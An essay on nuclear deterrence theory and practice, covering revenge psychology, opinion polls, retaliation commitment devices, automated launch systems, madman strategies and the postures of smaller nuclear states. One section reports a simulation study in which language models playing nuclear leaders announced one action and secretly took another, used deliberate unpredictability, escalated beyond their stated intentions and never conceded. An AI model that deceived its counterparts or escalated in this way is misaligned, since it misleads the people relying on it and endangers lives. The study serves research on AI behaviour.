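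In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the American philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to act on. He described a situation in which someone can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by sincerely intending to harm innocent people if it happens. The intention would very likely work, and the threatened harm is at most slightly greater than the harm it would prevent. But once the attack has happened, carrying out the threat would plainly be wrong. We usually condemn bad intentions because they lead to bad acts, but a deterrent intention is meant to prevent the situation in which it would be acted on.

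Kavka's later *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) turned this into a difficulty for Gauthier. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You will get the money before the afternoon, and you keep it whether or not you drink. Kavka thought most people could not win the money, because they know they will have no reason to drink tomorrow, and nobody can intend to do something they fully expect to have no reason to do. A calculating government has the same problem with retaliation. It would like to intend to retaliate, but it knows it will have no reason to do so once deterrence has failed.

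Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, had another objection to Gauthier. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that an armed robber's threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but whatever the man does under its influence is still irrational. In the same way, it might be rational for a government to make itself vengeful without the revenge being rational. This seems right to me for surviving ministers, since no policy of theirs can prevent an attack that has already happened.

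Gauthier later moderated his position in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he proposed that a plan stays rational only if continuing with it leaves the agent better off than never having adopted it. A promise can pass this test, but a failed nuclear threat does not, because the government that retaliates ends at −100, whereas without the threat its worst outcome would have been −90.

The main objection to Kavka is moral. John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987) that anyone who is ready to kill innocent people under some condition already has a murderous will, even if the condition never arises. They held that good results cannot excuse the intention. Kavka also accepted an awkward consequence of his own argument: a rational and good person could not form the intention to retaliate, and might have to become a worse person to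 do so. A leader who changed in this way would still run the rest of the government.

In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), the Princeton philosopher David Lewis doubted that real deterrence depends on an intention to retaliate. He argued that an enemy is deterred by what the other side's weapons might do, whatever that side's leaders privately intend. This is close to Bundy's existential deterrence, and it does not help a minister decide whether to retaliate after an attack.

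### The taste for revenge

The value of 15 for revenge was invented, but there is some evidence that people do value revenge. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It*, argue that the human desire for revenge makes a second strike believable. In their account, revenge evolved because it discouraged others from doing harm, but people seek it because they expect it to feel good. The prospect of revenge deters because an enemy cannot dissuade an avenger by pointing out that retaliating will achieve nothing.

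They distinguish revenge from proportionate punishment. Anger drives punishment, which aims to change the opponent's behaviour and leaves room for a settlement. Hatred drives revenge, which aims to make the opponent suffer and tends to go far beyond the original harm. They cite an experiment on the Arab-Israeli conflict by Eran Halperin and colleagues, in which making people angry increased their support for compromise, while making them feel hatred reduced it. If leaders respond similarly, those acting from anger might destroy one city in return for one of their own, and only those acting from hatred would launch all their remaining weapons.

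The same theory suggests that threats on behalf of others are hard to believe because losing someone else's land does not provoke the same anger. McDermott and colleagues think this is partly why some states station a few advisers on an ally's territory. The advisers could not stop an invasion, but their deaths would provoke that anger.

APS Observer's *The Complicated Psychology of Revenge* (2011) describes a Swiss experiment in which people trusted a partner to split a pot of money and the partner kept it all. Brain scans showed that while the victims spent a minute considering whether to punish the partner, activity rose in the caudate nucleus, which processes rewards, suggesting that they expected revenge to feel good. But McDermott and colleagues also report studies in which most people felt worse after they had retaliated. This hardly matters for deterrence, because people regret retaliating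 only after they have decided to do it.

The players had lost a pot of money, which is far less than is at stake in a nuclear war. They were also punishing the person who had cheated them, while a strike on cities would mostly kill people who had no say in the attack. McDermott and colleagues write that policymakers have often committed themselves readily to nuclear retaliation, but those commitments were threats, and no leader has yet had to carry one out. The psychology makes it reasonable for an attacker to fear revenge, but it does not justify treating a second strike as certain, as the article sometimes does.

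### What Israelis and others tell pollsters

Between 1986 and 1998, Israel's Jaffee Center for Strategic Studies asked in polls when using nuclear weapons would be justified. *Israeli Public Opinion Polls* (Jewish Virtual Library, 2013) collects the results. Each range below covers the years in which the centre asked that question.

| Circumstance | Share calling nuclear use justified |
|---|---|
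| In response to a nuclear attack | 98–99% |
| In response to a gas or biological attack | 84–86% |
| To avoid defeat in war | 45–60% |
| If an enemy took the Golan Heights | 18–21% |
| Instead of using the regular army | 8–13% |

Support for using nuclear weapons was lower when less was at stake, much as we would expect from the game. Almost everyone accepted a second strike, about half accepted first use to avoid defeat, and few would have used nuclear weapons over the Golan Heights.

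The 99% figure needs some caution because it is hard to reconcile with another 1986 poll result. *An Illusional Nuclear Taboo* (Horschig, 2021) cites polls in which only 36% of Israeli Jews that year called nuclear use justified "under certain circumstances". The two figures could both be right if the centre put the detailed question only to people who already accepted nuclear use in principle. The share who called nuclear use justified rose to 88% in 1991, the year of the Iraqi missile attacks, and had fallen to 67% by 1993.

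Survey experiments can show more than polls about why people answer as they do, because researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare their answers. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) reports one such experiment with American, British, French and Israeli citizens. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons, the French and Americans were about equal, and the British were the least willing. In each country, a majority or near majority supported a nuclear strike when it would work better than a conventional one, but support fell as civilian deaths rose. Answers also varied with how strongly people believed in retribution, which fits the idea that people value revenge for its own sake.

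Horschig reports figures from a 2018 version of the study, in which the target was a terrorist group. Even in Britain, 45.5% of respondents supported nuclear use. In all four countries, more than a quarter would have accepted a strike that killed about 100,000 foreign civilians if it prevented 3,000 casualties among their own people. But terrorists could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, which probably raised support. The Israeli sample also left out Arab citizens, about a fifth of the population.

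Horschig's own experiment in Israel included Arab citizens. Some respondents wrote about their own death and others wrote about food. After a word puzzle to distract them, they all read an invented news story in which Iran could now hit Israel with a nuclear weapon. They then said whether they would approve of an Israeli strike. Those who had written about death were more likely to support a nuclear strike. Horschig, in *Israel and the Nuclear Norm*, expects support for retaliation to be higher still, since respondents were judging a first strike and knew the threat was not real. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

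Americans respond to the stakes in a similar way. Post, Västfjäll and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 3,000 Americans for *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, using a scenario in which a nuclear strike on Iran would end a war and save some 20,000 American troops. Even people opposed to nuclear weapons became more accepting of the strike as the expected number of American deaths rose, and the effects were strongest among people with punitive attitudes.

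The possibility of retaliation seems to make people more careful. Schwartz (2024) cites a study in which most Americans and South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had threatened to use theirs. In Schwartz's own experiments, three in the United States and one in India, participants approved of a nuclear strike by an ally or partner about as readily as one by their own government. If that held after a real strike, Israel might lose less foreign support by retaliating than its leaders fear, which would narrow the gap between −90 and −100.

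### From the public to the people who decide

None of these respondents had lost anyone in a nuclear attack, and none would have had to give the order. A prime minister would have advisers, some knowledge of what the enemy could still do, and perhaps only minutes to decide. Most of the experiments also asked about first use against an enemy that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so they provide little evidence about a second strike against one that could.

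Evidence on officials is limited. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use* (2025) reports an experiment in which British members of parliament and American and British government employees were more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a non-nuclear enemy when told that the public supported it. They answered in peacetime, and most have no part in nuclear decisions, but the results suggest that public attitudes have some bearing on what a government would do.

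The officials in the Prague study also found other countries' nuclear threats more believable when the public in those countries supported them. If officials in Tehran judge Israel the same way, polls showing that nearly all Israelis would approve of retaliation strengthen Israel's deterrent somewhat, regardless of what its ministers would do.

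## Ways to make retaliation more certain

A government that expects its surviving leaders to hesitate to retaliate, or thinks its enemies expect them to, can try to commit them before any attack. It can use a commitment device, which is an arrangement that makes a threat harder to abandon later. Nuclear weapons must always fire when a legitimate leader orders it and must never fire otherwise, a pair of requirements that the American political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. Most steps that make the weapons more certain to fire when ordered also increase the risk that they will fire without a legitimate order.

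### Orders written in advance

Each new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each of the country's missile submarines. Each captain keeps the letter in a safe and opens it only if an attack has destroyed the government and killed both the prime minister and the deputy chosen for nuclear decisions. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, the options include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the choice to the captain, and joining an ally's navy. Officials destroy the letters unread when the prime minister leaves office.

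These letters of last resort deal with an attack on the leadership. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of killing everyone able to order retaliation raised the chance of no retaliation from 3% to about 13%. A letter already aboard the submarine removes that extra risk if it contains an order to retaliate and the crew obeys.

But the letter may not order retaliation. A prime minister who thinks revenge pointless can write "do nothing" without weakening deterrence, because the enemy cannot read it. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, told Hennessy that he would have retaliated if he had thought it necessary, though he could never have forgiven himself. Denis Healey, a defence secretary who had been one of the nuclear deputies in the 1960s, said he would not have given the order. An attacker that had to guess which view would prevail would still face a chance of retaliation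 far above the 9% needed to deter it in the earlier example.

### Authority passed down

A leader can also let military commanders fire nuclear weapons if the leadership is dead or out of contact. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated nuclear authority in various circumstances. Delegation makes retaliation more likely because an attacker would have to kill more people to prevent it. It also means more people could start a nuclear war by mistake or against orders.

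Suppose each commander with launch authority has a 30% chance of surviving an attack and retaliating, and a 0.2% chance of firing wrongly during a crisis. If they act independently, the chances are as follows.

| Commanders with authority | Chance that at least one retaliates | Chance that at least one fires wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 66% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 97% | 2.0% |

Increasing the number of commanders from three to ten more than triples the danger of an accidental war, but three were already more than enough to deter the attacker in the earlier example. A government might still want ten if it thought its enemy was unusually willing to gamble.

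### The Soviet Perimeter system

During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked:

1. Someone had to switch the system on.
2. Sensors then looked for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
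4. If the link was dead, the system assumed that the leaders were too, and passed launch authority to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

Perimeter therefore left the last decision to a human. It was also less vulnerable to false alarms than a system that acted on warning alone. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and did not report it up the chain of command. That false alarm would not have triggered Perimeter, because no bomb had exploded. A nuclear accident on Soviet soil during a communications failure might have triggered it, and the officer in the bunker would then have had to decide whether to launch.

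The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter enemies who did not know it existed. The Western public learned of it only in 1993, when the American analyst Bruce Blair described it. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on the system, told Wired in 2009 that it was partly meant to calm the Soviet leadership. Leaders who were sure of retaliation after their own deaths had less reason to launch in a hurry on a doubtful warning. If Yarynich was right, Perimeter reduced one risk of accidental war, although making retaliation more certain usually increases the risk of such a war.

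### North Korea's 2022 law

North Korea made its arrangements public in a law of 8 September 2022. If an attack endangers the nuclear command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", as translated in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. The strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance", according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. "Automatically" probably means that officers would carry out standing orders, since there is no public evidence that North Korea has a machine like Perimeter.

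The clause is meant to deter a decapitation strike, an attack intended to kill the leaders before they can order retaliation. American and South Korean forces have simulated one in joint exercises. Killing Kim Jong Un would not remove the danger of a nuclear strike if his death triggered one.

The wording leaves much room for error, because "in danger" could cover anything from a bomb on the command bunker to a jammed radio. The law also permits nuclear use when an attack on the nuclear command is only "imminent", according to *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, an explainer from CSIS, an American research institute. A commander who lost contact with Pyongyang during an allied exercise might think the conditions for launch had been met. Analysts cited in Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive* warned at the time that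 handing launch authority to lower commanders in a crisis could lead to a catastrophic miscalculation. North Korea's planners had presumably considered this risk too. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), an analysis on the American website 38 North, describes the law's command provisions as a balancing act.

In May 2026, news outlets reported that North Korea had revised the law so that a nuclear strike would follow Kim's death. Fox News cited a report of a briefing by South Korea's intelligence service. But the revised clause quoted in The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* is nearly identical to the 2022 version. It is unclear whether any other part of the law changed.

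North Korea's parliament amended the constitution on 23 March 2026, and the government put the text online on 11 November, according to Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*. The new Article 89 explicitly gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate the authority to use them. The corresponding article in the 2023 version gave him command of all the armed forces without mentioning nuclear weapons, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture*. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) identifies the Nuclear Forces Command as the recipient of the delegated authority and says the article very probably just publicises plans that had existed for years.

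The constitution only permits Kim to delegate (he "may"), but the 2022 law requires that a strike "shall" follow. An attacker that hoped to kill Kim before he delegated would still have to worry about the standing plan. Andrei Lankov, a historian of Korea quoted by The News International, links the new emphasis to the 2026 war, in which American and Israeli attacks quickly killed much of Iran's leadership. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its case offers little evidence about whether such a clause would have protected it.

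### The Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, took the idea of certain retaliation to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a Doomsday Machine that could destroy all human life. A computer would set it off if, for example, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, and no human could stop it.

Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. He thought the Doomsday Machine might do better than existing weapons on the first four, but he rejected it because nobody could control it and one mistake would kill everyone. He also described a Homicide Pact Machine, which would destroy only the two countries at war. An Israeli threat to devastate an attacker resembles the homicide pact. The strikes on Moscow and European capitals that Ron Rosenbaum has speculated about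 are closer to the Doomsday Machine and harder to justify, because they would kill people who could have done nothing to prevent the war.

The values from the earlier game can be used to compare the harm from accidents with the benefit of deterrence. Suppose a government faces a 2% chance of attack each year, and being attacked without retaliating is worth −90. Its expected loss is 1.8 a year. An automatic system cuts the chance of attack to 0.5%, but it retaliates if an attack comes, and that outcome is worth −100. The expected loss from attack falls to 0.5 a year, a reduction of 1.3. A false launch is also worth −100, so the system is worth having only if the chance of a false launch is below 1.3% a year.

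The standard is much stricter in quieter times. If the chance of attack is only 0.1% a year, the expected loss without the system is 0.09. Even a system that prevented every attack would be worth having only if it fired by mistake less than once in about 1,100 years. This is a good reason to switch such a system on only in a crisis, as Perimeter's design allowed. But a crisis also raises the chance of a mistake, because communications are more likely to fail and forces to be on alert.

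Kahn's machine also makes retaliation more certain than deterrence requires. Suppose an officer like the one in Perimeter's bunker would refuse to launch after 30% of real attacks but would also stop 90% of false alarms. The chance of retaliation would drop from 100% to 70%, still far above the 9% threshold for deterrence, and the risk of accidental war would fall by 90%, so removing the officer would be a serious mistake.

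### A threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described how a government could use the risk of an accident as the threat itself, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". Schwartz and Horowitz retell his example of two mountain climbers tied together. One climber cannot believably threaten to jump, because both would die, but he can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. The other may give in to end the danger.

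This helps with threats over something smaller than a state's survival. In the earlier example of a lost border district, giving in was worth −20 to the defender and a nuclear disaster −100. Suppose the defender puts its nuclear forces on high alert instead of threatening a deliberate strike, and the alert carries a 10% chance of that disaster. If the invader withdraws whenever disaster does not happen, the alert is worth −10, which is better than the −20 from giving in. If the invader stays, the alert is worth −28. The defender should run the risk only if it thinks the invader is at least about 44% likely to withdraw when no disaster happens.

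An invader can make the same threat by staying and letting the danger grow. The side that can stand the risk longer wins, unless an accident happens first. Such a contest favours the government that cares more about the outcome, which would usually be the one defending its own territory. A serious drawback is that it also favours reckless governments.

In Avner Cohen's account of Israeli doctrine, a demonstration explosion comes before any real attack. This fits Schelling's idea quite well, because exploding a bomb over an empty desert shows the invader that events may soon be out of anyone's control, without destroying anything of value.

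### What is public about Israel

Israel has published nothing about who can order a nuclear strike, so the table mostly records gaps.

| Device | Example elsewhere | Public evidence for Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Orders written in advance | Britain's letters | None |
| Authority passed to commanders | United States, North Korea | None |
| Partly automatic launch | Soviet Perimeter | None |
| Protected command posts | Soviet bunkers | Israeli press reports of an underground government command centre near Jerusalem |
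| Forces that can survive a first strike | British submarines | Six submarines, with an unconfirmed nuclear role |
| Reputation for irrationality | Richard Nixon | A second-hand remark credited to Moshe Dayan |

Israel censors reporting on the subject, so the absence of evidence means little. If Israel has nuclear-armed submarines at sea, it has presumably decided what their captains should do if they lose contact with Tel Aviv. Their orders could range from retaliating to sailing to a friendly port.

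Israel seems unlikely to have an automatic retaliation system. Analysts think it keeps its warheads in storage, so people would have to mount them on missiles before a computer could launch them. The sensors in the Soviet Perimeter system could detect nuclear explosions, but no sensor can detect when a conventional invasion is about to destroy a state. An automatic system might therefore serve the second-strike version of the Samson Option, but not the threat to use nuclear weapons first against an invader.

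### Experiments on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether an automated nuclear threat frightens people more than one that leaves the decision to a leader. Participants read two versions of a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. In the first, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the second, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, and others read that an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically.

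The researchers ran the experiment on 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024, and 117 British members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024. The MPs read both explicit threats in random order.

| Finding | First public study | MPs |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit threat compared with ambiguous one | Share who thought nuclear use likely rose from 35% to 56% | Average estimate of nuclear use rose from about 34% to 39% |
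| Automated threat compared with human one: belief that Russia would carry it out | 12 points higher | No significant difference |
| Automated threat compared with human one: willingness to defy it | Lower | About 9 points lower |
| Automated threat compared with human one: expected risk of accidental use | 13 points higher | No significant difference |

In the second public study, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

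The MPs thought a computer and Putin were about equally likely to fire, yet they were less willing to defy the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a new technology, or may have thought that backing down from a computer would be easier to explain to voters. The first explanation fits Schelling well, since nobody can negotiate with a launch system once it is running.

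The explicit threats also had drawbacks for the side that made them. Compared with the ambiguous warning, they made the public see Russia as more dangerous and made people more willing to raise defence spending and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons.

MPs usually have no part in nuclear decisions, and answering a survey carries none of the pressure of a real crisis. Participants also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government could rarely be so sure, and a state could bluff by announcing a system it had not built.

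The scenario was also very different from a last-resort threat, because Russia was using nuclear weapons to protect a conquest. A threat to retaliate for the destruction of one's own country should already be easier to believe, so automation should add less to its credibility. The comparison between ambiguous and explicit threats is more relevant to Israel. It suggests that opacity reduces credibility to some extent, although among MPs the loss was only about four or five percentage points.

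Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation. They worry that a government might adopt it for the advantage it offers. They also note that Britain, China, France and the United States have made policy commitments to limit the role of AI in nuclear command.

### The madman theory

A leader who cannot automate retaliation can try to seem irrational instead. A threat that would be senseless to carry out becomes believable if the enemy thinks the leader is irrational. Daniel Ellsberg, an American analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, lectured on "the political uses of madness" in 1959.

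The idea is usually called the "Madman Theory," a name that H. R. Haldeman, an aide to Richard Nixon, attributed to Nixon in a 1978 memoir. Haldeman recalled that Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe he might do anything to end the war, including using nuclear weapons. In October 1969 Nixon secretly raised the alert level of American nuclear forces, and nuclear-armed bombers patrolled over Alaska. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri, who reconstructed the episode in 2003, concluded that Soviet intelligence noticed the alert but that it did not bring the help with Vietnam that Nixon wanted. They also found that some of the bombers had flown in unsafe conditions, which created a real risk of an accident.

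The Israeli version is the "mad dog" remark that Martin van Creveld attributed to Dayan more than twenty years after Dayan's death. Because it was reported so late and secondhand, the remark is weak evidence of Dayan's views and no evidence of Israeli policy.

The mad dog strategy can backfire because a state that seems likely to strike without provocation gives its enemies a reason to attack first. In the deterrence formula given at the start, the attacker is deterred when it puts the chance of retaliation above a threshold of 9%. If a reputation for madness raises its estimate from 5% to 15%, that is enough to deter it. But if the same reputation makes the attacker fear that Israel will strike anyway, so that it expects to lose 20 by waiting, the threshold rises to 27% and the attacker is no longer deterred.

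In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), the political scientist Roseanne McManus distinguished several kinds of apparent madness. A leader may reason normally but have extreme preferences, or may fail to weigh consequences at all. Either condition may apply to one issue or to the leader's whole character. She used the cases of Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi to argue that extreme preferences on a single issue help most in bargaining, because opponents can believe both the threat and the promise that the leader will leave them alone if they comply. In a later statistical study, she found that a reputation for madness generally weakened deterrence, though it could help in some crises.

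The Samson image fits the type that McManus considers helpful much better than the mad dog image does. A government that would do anything to prevent a second Holocaust, but behaves predictably otherwise, gives its enemies a clear reason to avoid one kind of attack.

*Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz, 2023) reports five survey experiments that tested the domestic effects of seeming mad. It gave a leader a limited advantage against foreign opponents but reduced the leader's support at home, which could weaken the strategy. Respondents were again judging imaginary leaders. Amichai Eliyahu's 2023 remark about a nuclear strike on Gaza is a small real example. Netanyahu rejected the remark and suspended Eliyahu from cabinet meetings, whereas a government that wanted to look mad would have kept quiet.

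### Payne's simulated crises

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence*, a study in which language models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Payne ran 21 games, totalling 329 turns, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

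Nuclear threats seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that includes alerts and threats as well as strikes. For tactical nuclear strikes and anything more severe, the rate was 18%. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

Gemini openly tried the madman strategy, describing its unpredictability as a tool. Its actions matched its announcements only half the time, compared with roughly three-quarters for the other two models. It won 4 of its 12 games against other models, while Claude won 8. Claude was reliable when little was at stake but went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. These results agree with McManus's view that general unpredictability is a poor strategy, though 12 games is a very small sample.

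The games also included accidents, in which a nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15% chance of becoming more extreme, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended. Three choices ended in all-out nuclear war, but only one was deliberate. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step and an accident escalated it. Both happened in games with a deadline, when GPT-5.2 was facing defeat. In games without a deadline, it was so restrained that it lost every time.

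The 25% is a poor estimate of how often human leaders would back down. Under the game's rules, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, so a model that made concessions gave up territory. The prompts also described one leader as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. The models had no cities or families to lose, and Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

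Every game also began with a crisis already under way, so the results could not include any attacks that nuclear weapons had prevented. The simulations are more useful for finding weaknesses in an argument. In one game, two copies of Claude found each other's threats highly believable, but both escalated anyway. They reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. Making retaliation more believable therefore does not always make an opponent more careful.

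## Last-resort threats by other smaller nuclear states

Every state with a small nuclear arsenal has to decide which attacks the weapons should deter and how early in a war it would use them. Other states have made different choices from Israel, and most have been more open about them.

### Narang's three postures

The political scientist Vipin Narang compared six "regional powers" in *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014): China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. He left out Britain because he thought it had given up an independent deterrent by placing its forces under NATO. He sorted the six by nuclear posture, meaning a state's nuclear forces together with its plans, command arrangements and signals for using them, and found three kinds:

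- In a catalytic posture, a state uses its weapons to draw in a powerful patron, usually the United States. For example, a government that is losing a war might prepare a nuclear test where American satellites will see it, hoping that Washington will step in.
- In an assured retaliation posture, a state threatens a second strike if an enemy uses nuclear weapons against it.
- In an asymmetric escalation posture, a state threatens early first use against a conventional attack, for instance by firing at tank columns soon after they cross the border.

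In a published debate about the book, McAllister, Coe and colleagues (2015), in *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17*, set out how Narang thinks governments choose:

1. A state with a reliable patron adopts a catalytic posture.
2. A state with no patron and a stronger conventional enemy nearby adopts asymmetric escalation.
3. For a state with neither, the choice depends on how far its leaders trust their own military. Leaders who want tight control choose assured retaliation. Leaders who trust their officers choose asymmetric escalation if they can afford it.

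Narang classifies Israel's nuclear posture as catalytic from 1966 to 1990 and as assured retaliation since 1991. He thinks Israel changed its posture because it felt abandoned by the United States after the Gulf War. Andrew Coe, one of the reviewers, has a simpler explanation. Iraq's defeat left Israel with the strongest conventional forces in the region, so it no longer needed a patron to rescue it and had nothing to gain from threatening early nuclear use. Coe's explanation is stronger here, because Narang's theory predicts that Israel should have moved to asymmetric escalation, and he accepts that it did not.

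Neither classification describes Israel as planning to use nuclear weapons early against an invading army. A last-resort threat can support a catalytic posture, because a patron has more reason to act quickly if it fears what its client might do alone. Some writers believe Israel put this kind of pressure on Washington in 1973, though the evidence is disputed.

### Which postures deter conventional attack

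Earlier statistical studies usually counted a state as either nuclear or non-nuclear. Narang (2013), in *What Does it Take to Deter?*, compared nuclear postures instead and found that only asymmetric escalation deterred opponents from starting and escalating conventional conflicts. Assured retaliation did not deter intense conventional attacks, and small arsenals had little success. If he is right, McGeorge Bundy's "existential deterrence" does not extend from nuclear attack to conventional war.

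Coe mainly criticizes the analysis for omitting causes that could affect both the posture and the number of attacks. A state in a dangerous region may suffer many attacks whatever it plans to do with its weapons. If such states often have catalytic postures, the posture will look useless even if it prevented some wars.

Narang replied that he had included a measure of the conventional balance, which captures much of the danger. He added that states choose asymmetric escalation because they face serious threats, so the bias should make that posture look less effective than it is. This supports his finding about asymmetric escalation better than the one about the other two postures. Israel before 1991 and Pakistan before 1998 had catalytic postures and dangerous neighbours, and their wars may have had more to do with those neighbours than with their postures.

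Another problem is that the finding depends heavily on Pakistan. The data cover more than a million pairs of states, but Narang classifies only two regional powers, France and Pakistan, as asymmetric escalators. France was allied with the United States throughout, which gave the Soviet Union another good reason not to attack it.

Narang does not recommend asymmetric escalation to every state, even if it works, because preparing for early use raises the risk of using nuclear weapons by mistake.

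### Proportional deterrence

The French general Pierre Gallois gave the classic account of how a weak state can deter a strong one in *The Balance of Terror* (1961). The weaker state only has to threaten more damage than its enemy would gain by conquering it, so it does not need to match the enemy's arsenal. Gallois called this proportional deterrence.

Suppose that an attacker values the conquest of France at G, and that French retaliation would do damage D but leave the attacker in possession of the country. The net loss C in the earlier formula is then D − G, and the chance of retaliation needed to deter the attacker becomes

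p > G / D

If conquering France is worth 10 to an attacker and France can do damage of 40, the threshold for deterrence is a 25% chance of retaliation. If conquering the United States is worth 100, a force that can do damage of 40 would not deter the attacker even if retaliation were certain. The United States would need to threaten damage of 400 for the same 25% threshold. In this example, a country that is a tenth as valuable to conquer needs a tenth of the destructive power.

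Charles de Gaulle, France's president from 1959 to 1969, reportedly said that nobody would lightly attack people able to kill 80 million Russians, even if the attacker could kill 800 million French.

The French sociologist Raymond Aron was not convinced, because the Soviet Union could have wiped out France in reply. Carrying out the threat would have been suicide, and Soviet leaders knew it, which lowers p in the formula. Gallois could answer that a modest p is enough when D is several times G.

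More seriously, G may be much larger than the value of the country itself. A Soviet government fighting for the whole of western Europe would have had more at stake than France alone. If overcoming French resistance would win it a prize worth 30, the threshold would rise from 25% to 75%.

### France after the Île Longue speech

French presidents have long said that they would use nuclear weapons to protect the country's "vital interests", which they deliberately leave vague. They also keep the option of a single nuclear strike as a final warning before full retaliation. France could therefore use nuclear weapons first, and before its survival was in immediate doubt.

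President Emmanuel Macron announced changes to French nuclear policy at the Île Longue submarine base on 2 March 2026. France will increase its number of warheads for the first time since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech*. It will also stop publishing the total, according to the Atlantic Council's *What Macron’s changes to French nuclear policy mean for European security* (2026). Under a new policy of "forward deterrence", France will cooperate with eight European countries, AFP's *France to increase nuclear warheads, work with allies to protect Europe* (2026) reports. The Egmont Institute's *Dissuasion avancée* reports that Macron presented the policy as a complement to NATO's deterrent.

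News reports differed from Macron's speech on whether the jets France sends to its allies could carry nuclear weapons. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Macron says France will allow temporary deployment of nuclear-armed jets* (2026) reported that they could. Ifri, a French research institute, points out that Macron mentioned only "elements of our strategic air forces" and never explicitly said that warheads would go with them. The French text also implies that France would send the aircraft only in a crisis. Dispersing them would make them harder to destroy in a first strike, even if the warheads stayed in France.

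Gallois's formula suggests why Macron might want both more warheads and closer cooperation. If France's force had to protect its partners too, the prize for an attacker would be larger. If the prize rose from 10 to 40, France would need to threaten damage of 160 instead of 40 to keep the threshold at 25%. More warheads would help France threaten that damage, but they wouldn't resolve doubts about whether a French president would risk Paris for Warsaw. Macron spoke most firmly about France itself. He promised never to hesitate in protecting its vital interests and said that if France used its arsenal, "no state could avoid it", according to the Greek newspaper To Vima (2026).

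### Britain's Moscow criterion

For much of the Cold War, British planners judged their nuclear force by whether it could destroy Moscow without American help. This standard, known as the Moscow criterion, was far lower than Robert McNamara's, which was the ability to kill 20 to 25% of the Soviet population. Moscow had about 8 million people in the late 1970s, roughly 3% of the Soviet population. The British were relying on Soviet leaders to value their capital much more highly than its share of the population would suggest.

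Moscow was also the only Soviet city defended against long-range missiles. To get through that defence, Britain spent about £1 billion on an upgrade called Chevaline, which replaced one of the three warheads on each submarine missile with decoys and other equipment. David Owen, foreign secretary from 1977 to 1979, thought the standard was too demanding and that the prospect of a million Soviet dead would be enough. Gallois's reasoning supports Owen's view, since the damage Britain threatened had to outweigh only what the Soviet Union would gain by defeating it. But nobody knew how much that was, and a British government that guessed too low would have discovered its mistake only when deterrence failed.

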